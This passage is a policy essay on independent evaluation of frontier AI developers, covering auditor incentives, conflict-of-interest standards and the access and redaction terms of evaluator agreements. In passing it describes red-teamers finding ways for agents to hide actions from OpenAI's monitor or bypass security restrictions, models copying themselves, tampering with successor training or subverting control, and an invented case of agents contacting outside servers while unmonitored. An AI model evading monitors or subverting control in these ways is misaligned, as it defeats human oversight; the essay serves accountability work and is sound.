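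3. They sent staff from independent engineering colleges to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. These repeat visits are called back-checks. The colleges were not allowed to audit this class of plant themselves, so they were not competing for the auditors' business.
4. In the second year, they tied pay to accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

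To score accuracy, the researchers subtracted the back-check reading for each pollutant from the auditor's reading and divided the result by the standard deviation of the back-check readings. They averaged these scores separately for water and air pollutants, then averaged the two. An auditor whose readings matched the back-checks exactly scored 0.

Near the end of the second year, the same colleges also back-checked a sample of plants in the control group. In that group, 29 percent of audits falsely reported a reading as below the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. Auditors in the treatment group were 23 percentage points less likely to do this, a fall of about 80 percent. Control auditors' readings averaged 0.30 standard deviations below the back-checks, and the treatment closed between 50 and 70 percent of this gap.

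In the first year, 9 of 42 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and in the second year 15 of 34 did. Comparing each of these firms' work under the two systems gave much the same result, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

The plants also became cleaner. A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the treatment group, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. Accurate reports put those plants at the greatest risk, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

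The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each part contributed. They have non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped in its own right. They also argue that each part depends on the others. Without back-checks, better-paid auditors can still take side payments. Back-checks do little if plants can still choose lenient auditors, and random assignment does little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of the work.

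### What carries over to AI

The most useful lesson for AI is that the same firms in Gujarat reported much more honestly when new rules changed their incentives, even though psychologists had argued that auditors deeply involved in a client's affairs cannot stay impartial. Hiring people of good character to evaluate AI models is sensible, but it doesn't remove the need for better rules. The old system's three-year limit is also a warning, since making a company change auditors regularly achieves little if the company picks the next one.

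Some of the conditions that made the experiment work are missing in AI. The regulator could order plants to accept their assigned auditors, and could cut off the plants' electricity. No comparable authority assigns evaluators to AI developers, and a more honest report may change little if nobody acts on it. The experiment also doesn't show how to fund a central pool, because the researchers raised the money themselves.

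Back-checks are also harder with AI. Two teams can measure the same pollutant at the same outlet with the same equipment, but the results of AI tests depend heavily on the setup. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of control over AI systems, told NPR that it is very difficult to draw conclusions from test results much beyond the specific settings of the test. If a second team gets a different result, that may not mean the first team cheated. The most practical back-check would be for another group to rerun only a random share of the original tests, using the saved code and records.

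Few organisations are qualified to evaluate the most capable models. Gujarat had more willing auditors than its scheme needed, but METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said that her organisation struggles to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. Evaluators also have different specialities, so a random draw could assign experts on biological weapons to study a developer's training records. Someone other than the developer could instead choose the evaluator and randomly select which findings get a back-check.

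Industrial plants in Gujarat knew the dates of ordinary audits in advance and could run their pollution controls harder on those days. AI developers could similarly prepare a model for tests they have already seen, so SecureBio, a biosafety nonprofit that evaluates AI models, keeps a separate set of test tasks private.

### The Forum's letter and standard

Evaluators have started to write rules of their own. The AI Evaluator Forum is an industry group with twelve member organisations, chaired by Transluce's head of governance, Conrad Stosz. On 18 September 2026 it published an open letter that more than 100 people had signed, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out five conditions:

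1. Evaluators should be meaningfully independent and have full editorial control. Developers should not own or govern them, have other significant commercial business with them, or make any payment depend on their findings.
2. Developers should bring in several organisations with different expertise, and let them report where they disagree with one another or with company staff.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and access. Developers should limit non-disclosure agreements and redactions, and let evaluators speak directly to their boards.
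4. Developers should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, whether through lawsuits or money. Evaluators need funding that they can rely on even after an unwelcome report.
5. Evaluators should have the access that a developer's own highly privileged staff would have for the same work, with exceptions for data that belongs to customers and other third parties.

The first condition rules out the worst arrangements but still lets a developer choose its evaluator, pay it a flat fee, and decide whether to rehire it. In Gujarat, the researchers took both the choice and the payment away from the plants. The fourth condition comes closest to that arrangement, though the letter does not specify who would provide the secure funding.

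The signatories point to AEF-1, the Forum's standard for independent evaluations, as an example of more detailed rules. Under section 2.2, the company whose system is being evaluated must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator. Evaluators must also publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy (section 2.3) and disclose potential conflicts (section 2.4). Items on an accompanying checklist include whether any staff on the evaluation also work for the developer or a direct competitor.

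Transluce wrote its policy to satisfy section 2.3, and the policy is stricter in some ways. It bars people from evaluating a developer's systems if they work for that developer or have a significant financial interest in it, including one held through a spouse or dependant. But Transluce counts donations as coming from a developer's employees only if the donors worked there when they gave, so its percentages would not include a donor who left last year and kept their shares.

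### Bak-Coleman's criticisms

In his November post, Bak-Coleman argued that funding an evaluation through a nonprofit does not make it independent. Billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities start evaluators, and staff move among all three. He asked how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluators were called "Cleaner Futures". His test, taken from METR's own policy, is whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail would trust the assessment materially less.

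After that post, people involved in the Forum contacted him and pointed him to AEF-1, but he was not persuaded. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, published in December, Bak-Coleman (2026) goes through gaps in the standard.

The checklist covers only current jobs, so it misses people who have just left a developer, recently finished consulting for one, or are discussing a job there. The journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman cites METR's assessment of Anthropic, in which one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job while the checklist answer on simultaneous employment was "No". He learned of the talks from METR's own disclosures, but the checklist does not require such disclosures, so readers cannot count on evaluators to make them.

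Section 2.2 also applies only to control by the company under evaluation. Under that rule, OpenAI could control an evaluator that assesses Anthropic, though the evaluator would have to disclose any shares OpenAI held in it. American heart associations treat ties to a competitor as relevant when they write medical guidelines. A panel member with such a tie may join the discussion but may not vote on the recommendations the tie affects.

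To show how the gaps combine, Bak-Coleman invents an evaluator who gives his shares in an AI company to his sister and starts an evaluation group with money from the charity of their father, who has invested in the company. During the evaluation, the company offers him a job at four times his salary. He also worries that he won't be invited back if his report is critical. According to Bak-Coleman, no specific question in the checklist would catch any of this. Bak-Coleman adds that AEF-1 allows donors to have undisclosed stakes in AI companies and cannot address companies' use of future access to influence evaluators.

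A few more questions would close the disclosure gaps on past jobs, job negotiations and donors' stakes. Disclosing an evaluator's interest in future access adds little, however, because readers already know that evaluators want to be invited back. The remedy is to have someone other than the developer decide whether the evaluator returns.

Bak-Coleman shows that ties exist, which is weaker evidence than the false readings in Gujarat. METR tested the internal monitoring systems of Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 and reported publicly that it had found new vulnerabilities in both. Banning everyone with past ties would also exclude many of the people who understand how developers work, including Barnes, who used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind. Bak-Coleman's point about public trust is stronger, because readers cannot tell whether a tie influenced a report, and the evaluators themselves may not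 know.

### Three arrangements compared

On the same day as the Forum's letter, Anthropic announced that the consulting company Accenture would provide embedded evaluators, led by its AI business, Faculty. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in building this capacity over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for the work, but believes that pooled or government sources should fund it in the long term, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

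Anthropic and Accenture already had other business together. In December 2025, Anthropic announced a joint business group built around Claude, and training on Claude for about 30,000 Accenture staff (Anthropic, 2025). Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* compared this business with the Forum's condition against other significant commercial business. On a plain reading, the arrangement fails that condition.

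There is a reasonable case for the deal anyway. Nonprofits cannot hire fast enough, and Accenture says that Faculty has already tested models for some of the leading laboratories. Each company can also work with others, as ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reported. Accenture hardly needs the fee, since even Anthropic's whole billion would come to $200 million a year, or about 0.3 percent of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. However, a harsh report could damage its joint business with Anthropic, which may matter far more to Accenture than the evaluation work. It would be safer to use Faculty for testing that needs many people, and to ask an evaluator without such ties to judge whether Anthropic keeps its commitments.

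METR has the cleanest finances of the three. It says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, and in August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. That would cover only about four months of spending at the rate Anthropic plans for its part of the Accenture project. AFP reported that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR's statement doesn't fully address his objection, because it doesn't cover investors or ordinary employees.

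METR's remaining weakness is that it depends on Anthropic for access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic is setting up three levels of outside assessment, and that METR was the first evaluator at the top level and is so far the only one. METR therefore has more to lose than any other evaluator if the relationship ends.

Goodfire, a startup that studies the internal workings of AI models, is one of four organisations OpenAI chose for its embedded assessments in November 2026. Altman and other OpenAI leaders had spoken with it several times that summer, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. A senior OpenAI executive proposed buying it for more than $5 billion, over four times its February valuation of $1.25 billion. Goodfire's managers reportedly declined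 because they thought it could be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several developers, according to *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, an account of The Information's report by the Chinese technology site IT之家.

Goodfire's refusal kept OpenAI from owning it, but the reported motive was commercial. Goodfire's owners still have a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, which is a potential customer and could make another offer. An evaluator hoping for a job at OpenAI would have a similar conflict. Anthropic also invested $1 million in Goodfire in 2025. Bak-Coleman points out that AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose this stake if Anthropic still holds it, but would not bar the assessment. Goodfire's findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, and thezvi thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. Such work can be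 valuable as long as OpenAI doesn't present it as independent oversight.

### A procedure for selection, disclosure and replacement

A developer and its overseers could adopt most of the following without a new law. The time limits and shares are starting points, some borrowed from Gujarat and *PNAS*.

1. **List the candidates.** A body that the developer does not control, such as a government institute or a group of funders, lists the organisations able to do the work. The developer may object to one of them in writing, on grounds of security or a conflict of interest.
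2. **Choose.** The same body makes the choice, by lot if at least three candidates are equally suitable. If only one organisation is qualified, the body appoints it and publishes its ties.
3. **Pay from a pool.** Developers pay into a common fund in advance. The fund pays a fixed fee that covers the full cost of the work, whatever the evaluator finds.
4. **Disclose.** The evaluator publishes its staff's jobs and consulting for any developer over the past four years, along with shares held by them or their close relatives. It also publishes its major donors' stakes in AI companies and its other business with developers. Anyone who starts job talks with the developer or a competitor reports them the same day and leaves the project.
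5. **Back-check.** A second group, with no prospect of taking over the contract, reruns a random fifth of the tests. If the results differ, both groups publish their explanations.
6. **Replace.** The evaluator serves a fixed term of up to three years, and the selecting body decides on any renewal. The developer can ask that body to remove the evaluator early for a serious breach, such as a leak, but cannot do so alone. The outgoing evaluator keeps its access until a successor has started and received its notes.

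## Agreeing what evaluators may see and publish

Even an evaluator with secure funding and no ties to the developer may learn very little if the developer gives it access to only a few systems. It may also learn a lot but be unable to tell anyone. Its contract with the developer determines what it may see and what it may publish. In the autumn of 2026, two developers turned public pledges into contracts while reporters and evaluators watched.

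### From pledge to contract

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that developers let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Altman made his pledge of "employee-like access" the same day. Amodei wanted evaluators to have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that evaluators should have "editorial independence", according to Reuters.

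Two people familiar with the private talks told Reuters that as recently as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. One of them said that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. With new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said that its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

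Neither reply contradicts Reuters' account outright. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights over some evaluators, and OpenAI's denial concerned only the full text. A company that can remove any confidential passage doesn't need to approve the rest. Reuters also saw an existing contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Technology companies put similar terms in most of their contracts, so the restriction wasn't a special effort to silence evaluators.

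The same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. Suppose a developer has found a clever way to score a model's work during training, and the scoring accidentally rewards the model for hiding its mistakes. A competitor would like to know how the scoring works, and so would anyone trying to judge whether the model is safe.

On 14 October, METR publicly proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and be open about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day. Publicity from the Reuters story earlier that week may have helped, but the talks had apparently started to shift before it came out.

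OpenAI took another month, announcing agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. It said the agreements supported its commitments under the White House accord. thezvi pointed out that the announcement did not mention Altman's pledge.

### The five agreements

The table below sets out the public terms. The Anthropic terms come from NDTV, UA.News and CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. The OpenAI terms come from Transluce, UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, and OpenAI's announcement, as quoted by thezvi and in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A dash means none of these accounts gives the term, though the contract may still contain it.

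| Term | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI with Apollo | OpenAI with METR | OpenAI with Transluce | OpenAI with Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff numbers | Six | Six | — | —; OpenAI approves each person | — |
| Duration | — | Four months | — | Six weeks from early December | — |
| Systems open | Internal tools roughly matching those of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Selected models, checkpoints, code, training data and monitoring records, for agreed claims and periods | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; selected alignment tests, transcripts and safety documents | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
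| Employees who may be interviewed | No approved list announced; Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Those OpenAI authorises; Apollo can suggest others | — | Researchers OpenAI makes available | — |
| Right to publish | Findings on risks, incidents and practices, without prior approval | Two reports with Apollo's own conclusions | Findings, after redaction | Its own report, but no results on internal-only models | Findings as the work goes on, after redaction |
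| Grounds for redaction | Narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Confidential information | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information |
| Right to describe limits | Yes | Yes, including refused attestations | — | Yes, including refused requests for access | — |
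| Disputes | METR can question redactions in public | — | — | OpenAI contact, then executives and the board's Safety and Security Committee | — |
| Cooling-off period | — | — | — | — | — |

Anthropic's agreement promises METR roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and naming a specific job makes that promise easier to check. If the risk assessors can open a set of incident reports and METR cannot, METR has clear grounds for complaint. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits, and these categories are also among the grounds for redaction. METR should therefore seldom see material that Anthropic may redact, unless Anthropic interprets the categories broadly.

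OpenAI can limit both what Apollo sees and what it publishes. At the start, OpenAI can withhold material because sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. It can later ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from the finished reports. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold or redact anything merely because it is unfavourable, but this is hard to enforce because it depends on OpenAI's motive. Much of the evidence that would embarrass a developer is also confidential, so the developer can nearly always give an acceptable reason for holding it back.

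Transluce's staff will study at least one internal-only model in their pilot but cannot publish results about it. This is the most worrying restriction on publication because, as Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains, some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. A badly behaved model could, for instance, set up an unauthorised copy of itself inside the company or tamper with the training of its successor. Apollo argues that the Hugging Face incident came from problems early in development, which tests on a finished model could not have caught.

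The restriction keeps Transluce's complete findings from the public and from other developers who might be about to make the same mistake, although OpenAI's board committee will receive them and could act on them. A delay would be better than a ban. Transluce could publish results on an internal-only model when OpenAI releases it, or after six months if OpenAI hasn't released it by then.

The Goodfire terms are the vaguest. In *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), Mother Jones asked what "deep access" means, and the announcement doesn't define it. This would be a serious fault in an audit, but it matters less for work whose main readers are OpenAI's own researchers.

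### How Anthropic's tiers work

METR's terms are the best that Anthropic offers. The company is building a system of three tiers, in which an evaluator's rights depend on its tier:

1. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier. It has published a pilot review of one Anthropic risk report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the next.
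2. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can still redact their reports, and they can challenge the redactions publicly.
3. Evaluators in the top tier have access similar to an employee's, with much the same publication rights as the middle tier.

An evaluator's access and publication rights can expand. Anthropic has said it would consider expanding both for SecureBio after the current review. Anthropic was also in talks with Hugging Face, the victim of the July break-in, about becoming an evaluator.

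Starting small limits the risk, as it does for Schelling's donors. A leak from one chapter of one report does less harm than a leak from the whole training system.

But an evaluator in its trial period knows that Anthropic will decide both whether to approve its report for publication and whether the evaluator deserves promotion, so it may be tempted to soften the report a little. Readers couldn't tell if it had, and if Anthropic refused to approve a report, they would learn nothing about it.

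Anthropic could keep the benefits of a gradual start by changing two rules. It could publish the conditions for promotion in advance and limit them to things like keeping secrets and meeting deadlines, so that a harsh review could not count against an evaluator. It could also let every evaluator in the lowest tier announce that it has finished a review and whether Anthropic has approved the report, so that the public can see a refusal without learning anything confidential.

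### How OpenAI's attestation rule works

OpenAI's agreement with Apollo has a special rule for what employees say. Suppose an engineer mentions to an Apollo researcher that someone switched off a monitoring system for two weekends during a training run. The rule then works like this:

1. Apollo checks whether OpenAI has authorised the engineer to talk to it. If an unauthorised employee approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive.
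2. Apollo cannot publish the remark on the strength of the conversation alone. It looks for evidence in the records and systems it can already use, such as a gap in the monitoring logs.
3. If it finds the gap, it can report what the logs show, subject to the usual redactions.
4. If it finds nothing, it asks OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI formally confirms the fact, Apollo can publish it.
5. If OpenAI declines, Apollo leaves the fact out, but it can tell readers that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits the conclusions.

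Engineers will talk more freely under this rule because misremembered details, rumours and jokes can't turn up in a public report. An attestation is also better evidence than an anonymous remark, because OpenAI has put its name to it.

The rule's weakness is that OpenAI learns what Apollo has heard. If only four authorised engineers knew about the monitoring system, requesting an attestation about it nearly identifies the source. Apollo could reduce this risk by asking about many things at once, including some it already knows.

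Readers also have to decide what a refusal means. Suppose a quarter of the facts that evaluators ask about would embarrass the developer, and the developer refuses to confirm 80 percent of those. If it also refuses to confirm 40 percent of the harmless ones, then of every 100 requests it refuses 20 that are embarrassing and 30 that are harmless, so the chance that a refused fact is embarrassing is 40 percent. If it refuses only 10 percent of the harmless requests, that chance rises to about 73 percent.

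A developer can therefore make its refusals less suspicious by refusing often. To counter this, the evaluator should publish how many attestations it asked for and how many it received. The contract should also set a deadline for answers and make the developer choose among "true", "false", "we do not know" and "we will not say". Otherwise the developer can leave the question unanswered until the pilot is over.

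### Whether OpenAI kept its pledge

OpenAI opened up systems that outsiders rarely see. Lama Ahmad, its head of frontier assurances, said assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. This access includes source code, training data, checkpoints and monitoring systems, although no assessor gets all of it.

Critics mostly object that the assessors lack the access a colleague would have. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. She thinks interviews matter because employees can point out what outsiders have missed. Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed, called Altman's phrase an "awkward overpromise"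 that the company was quietly withdrawing.

OpenAI answered by citing the lack of standards and its plans to deepen the relationships. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and can request formal statements about things they learn informally.

The lack of standards is a fair reason to begin with pilots, but it does little to reconcile the terms with Altman's pledge. He compared evaluators with employees, whose access OpenAI knows, rather than promising to meet an industry standard.

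On a plain reading, the November terms fall short of the pledge of "employee-like" access. Transluce said its own access was not "employee-like", though it had good reason to be polite about its new partner. A better defence of the terms is that "employee-like" was never precise. A new hire on one team at a large company can't read everything either, and even METR's access at Anthropic excludes model architecture. But an ordinary employee can talk to colleagues without having them approved first.

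Critics also object to the evaluators' narrow scope, and here they are partly wrong. Korbak wanted evaluators with general access instead of people hired for a particular job. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published six weeks before the agreements, proposed that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims. Having a specific claim to test lets evaluators say when they have finished, whereas they might otherwise spend months on interesting material without reaching a conclusion.

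What matters is whether the access is as wide as the claim. OpenAI and Apollo agreed on four claims:

- Training did not give models a reason to subvert the company's control over them.
- Strong tests do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind subversion.

Even with limited access, Apollo could refute the third claim by finding a single clear case of subversion in internal use. But to support the claim, Apollo would need to look at internal use across many models and months, so limited access can seldom show that a developer is right. If Apollo examines one model and finds nothing, OpenAI should not be able to cite the result as support for the whole claim.

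Limited access may already be a problem in Apollo's safety pilot with OpenAI. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Researchers at Nightingale thought this could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive result. Apollo had earlier said the terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, though it signed them and called the pilot an ambitious first step. The announcement divided the work into two stages, so OpenAI may still grant more access.

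METR's agreement with OpenAI is similarly narrow. METR had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that goes against the developer's intentions, and had asked to analyse internal incidents. OpenAI agreed to an assessment of its largest reinforcement learning run and admitted in a footnote that this was narrower than METR's proposal. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, still depends on the two sides agreeing on its scope.

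thezvi found a more basic gap. None of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and keeps its own commitments, which he regards as an embedded evaluator's main job. All four are about models and the tools for watching them. An assessor could do excellent work under any of these agreements and never discover that a manager had skipped a required test.

### What six people can check

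Even complete access would leave evaluators with more material than they could read. Anthropic compared METR's role to that of the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected that banks get whole teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he argued that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and would spend most of their time keeping up with documents. He had seen two-person security audits find real problems wherever there was time to look, then give false assurance about the rest. In the same article, John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called the agreement the best news he had seen all week.

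Six people can learn a good deal from a random sample, even though Krell is right that they can't read everything. If 5 percent of a developer's training transcripts contain some problem, a random sample of 60 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them, since 0.95 to the power of 60 is about 0.05, and the size of the full collection hardly affects that chance.

Rare problems are much harder to find. If one transcript in a thousand contains the problem, the evaluators need to read about 3,000 for the same chance of finding it, assuming they recognise it whenever they see it. At 20 minutes each, reading them would take six people about four weeks of full-time work. So six people can thoroughly check a handful of claims, but not the dozens in a full safety report.

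Both calculations assume that the evaluators draw the sample themselves from a complete set of transcripts. If the developer picks the transcripts, even 3,000 of them may show nothing. Krell's two auditors had a similar problem because they chose where to look based on the time they had. A small team may therefore gain more from the right to see a full index of records and open any entry chosen at random than from several extra colleagues.

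Evaluators can also use AI to read for them, though this is somewhat less reliable. METR and Redwood Research relied heavily on AI agents to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

Krell proposed that Anthropic increase the number of embedded evaluators as its models become more capable. The contract could make this automatic, for example by adding two evaluators for each new model the company starts using internally. Anthropic has not announced such a term.

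### How earlier terms shaped the findings

Several earlier exercises show how publication rights affect a report. For its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, METR first wrote a private report for each participating developer. The developers then approved which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, independently of product launches, so there was no release deadline to meet.

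This process lets a developer control its own secrets, while the evaluator decides what to conclude publicly. The developer can't rewrite those conclusions, but it can still leave them weakly supported by approving very little evidence.

Any joint exercise also needs a rule for a developer that reads its private report and wants to leave. If developers can leave without being named, more will be willing to join. But if five join and the one with the worst results drops out, the public reads about four fairly careful companies and concludes that the industry is doing reasonably well. An evaluator can correct most of this false impression by announcing how many developers joined at the start, without naming them, and how many remained at the end.

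METR's review of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 worked differently because OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text. Even if the company cuts nothing, an evaluator who expects lawyers to read every line will probably write more cautiously from the start, and comparing drafts would not reveal this. METR disclosed the approval requirement, so readers could at least take it into account.

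Evaluators may hold back even when nobody has to approve what they publish. Reuters reported that METR and Redwood stood by their findings on the Hugging Face incident, but admitted that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted and redacted the report.

The clearest case is a pilot at OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August 2026, described in CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to attack the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. The researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. They found several new vulnerabilities. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, and another could have let Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, get around security restrictions and act with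 its user's full permissions.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose that it had done so. OpenAI told Reuters in October that evaluators can disclose major redactions, but this did not apply to its own pilot that summer. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future.

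Secrecy was sensible at first, because details of a vulnerability in a monitoring system would help anyone who wanted to exploit it, possibly including an AI agent. OpenAI later said it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, though METR and Redwood had not verified this. Redactions made for security should have an end date, because there is much less reason to keep the details secret once someone has verified a patch.

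METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports suggest that when evidence has to stay private, evaluators can help readers with little effort by marking the conclusions that rest on it. In 2025, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted report, an unredacted draft of an internal review, written answers to questions, and interviews with key employees, and METR tried to mark each conclusion that relied on this material. For a later report, METR saw five passages missing from the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

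METR (2026) read the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks from Claude Opus 4.6 and assessed the company's redactions against four criteria, including scope. Readers couldn't see the missing passages, but someone outside the company had checked whether there was a good reason to remove them. An evaluator can only do this if it sees the full text, so a developer that also withholds material from the evaluator can't get its redactions endorsed.

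### What evaluators owe in return

Developers have good reason to ask for firm promises from evaluators. METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and a careless conversation could reveal one company's training methods to the other. An evaluator that stores the secrets of several developers is also an attractive target for thieves.

In February 2026, METR published an outline of how it protects confidential access and information. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) sets out norms for publishing and security, and excludes anyone with a financial interest in a developer from evaluating that developer. Because evaluators can change their own rules, a developer will want the important ones in the contract, along with a duty to report any suspected leak within a day.

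During the summer pilot, OpenAI escorted the METR and Redwood researchers on site, and they worked on company devices that never left the premises. This protects secrets well, but escorts may discourage employees from speaking openly. Using company devices also leaves the developer in possession of the evaluators' notes, so the evaluators could suddenly lose their evidence if the relationship breaks down. The two sides could ask a trustee to hold an encrypted copy of the notes, which the evaluators could open only to complete a report or settle a dispute.

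Evaluators also have secrets to protect. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) calls this the mutual privacy problem, and explores cryptography and special hardware as ways to protect both sides. An evaluator that keeps its test questions private, as SecureBio does with some of its tasks, may still reveal them by running the tests on the developer's computers. The contract should at least forbid the developer from training on the evaluator's tests or looking at them before the evaluation ends.

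A developer may also want to approve the individual evaluators. OpenAI reviews each Transluce employee for security problems, confidentiality problems or conflicts of interest. Those are reasonable grounds, but a developer could use them to keep out a known critic. Requiring written reasons for each rejection, with a copy to the board committee, would make this harder.

Limits on work for competitors are more difficult. One measure in the October talks was a ban on working inside two developers at once. This stops evaluators from carrying fresh information back and forth, but it allows them to start at a competitor the day after they finish. A cooling-off period would make them wait, but none of the five agreements is known to include one.

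Cooling-off periods greatly reduce the number of projects evaluators can complete, because the field has so few qualified people. Suppose an evaluator has 24 suitable employees, who work in teams of six on four-month projects and move to a different developer each time. Without a cooling-off period, the four teams can complete 12 projects a year. If each team has to wait six months between projects, a project effectively takes ten months, and the total falls to just under five. The evaluator could keep its teams at the same developer for longer, but they would lose the chance to compare companies and might become too friendly with their hosts.

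The wait should therefore depend on what a person has seen. Someone who has only read test results could start work elsewhere immediately, while someone who has studied an unreleased training method might wait three months, or until the method is public. A longer wait makes sense before an evaluator takes a job at a competing developer, since a new employee has far more reason to use the secrets than an evaluator who will only write a report. The developer that benefits from the delay should help pay the person's salary during the wait, through the fund that pays for the evaluation.

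### A redaction clause

The following wording draws on the better terms above. The deadlines are only suggestions.

> 1. The evaluator sends the developer its full draft. The developer has ten working days to request redactions. After that, the evaluator may publish.
> 2. For each request, the developer marks the exact words, names a ground from paragraph 3, and explains in writing what harm publication would do.
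> 3. The grounds are: (a) personal or customer data; (b) legally privileged material; (c) details that would help someone attack a system the developer has not yet repaired; (d) technical details that would help a competitor build or train a model.
> 4. The developer may not redact a conclusion, the evaluator's confidence in it, the existence or seriousness of an incident, or whether the developer kept a published commitment.
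> 5. If less precise wording would prevent the harm, the evaluator uses it instead of removing the passage.
> 6. The evaluator marks every redaction and names its ground. It may say whether it agrees and how the redaction affects its conclusions.
> 7. If the two sides disagree, a referee whom both chose before the work began reads the full text and decides within five working days. If the referee misses the deadline, the evaluator publishes without the disputed words and marks the gap as disputed.
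> 8. A redaction under (c) ends when the evaluator confirms the repair. A redaction under (d) ends after 18 months unless the referee extends it.

The default rule in paragraph 7 favours the developer on the disputed words because nobody can take back a published secret, while the evaluator can add an omitted sentence later. It favours the evaluator on timing so that the developer gains nothing by prolonging the dispute.

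Suppose an evaluator writes this invented finding:

> For nine days in March, the monitoring system failed to record 31 percent of agent sessions in the Model K training run, because a restart had switched off the "mirror" setting on the scheduler. We examined backups of 400 unrecorded sessions and found 14 in which agents tried to reach outside servers. Most of these attempts occurred in tasks that gave agents extra points for each missing file they recovered, a method the developer uses to teach persistence.

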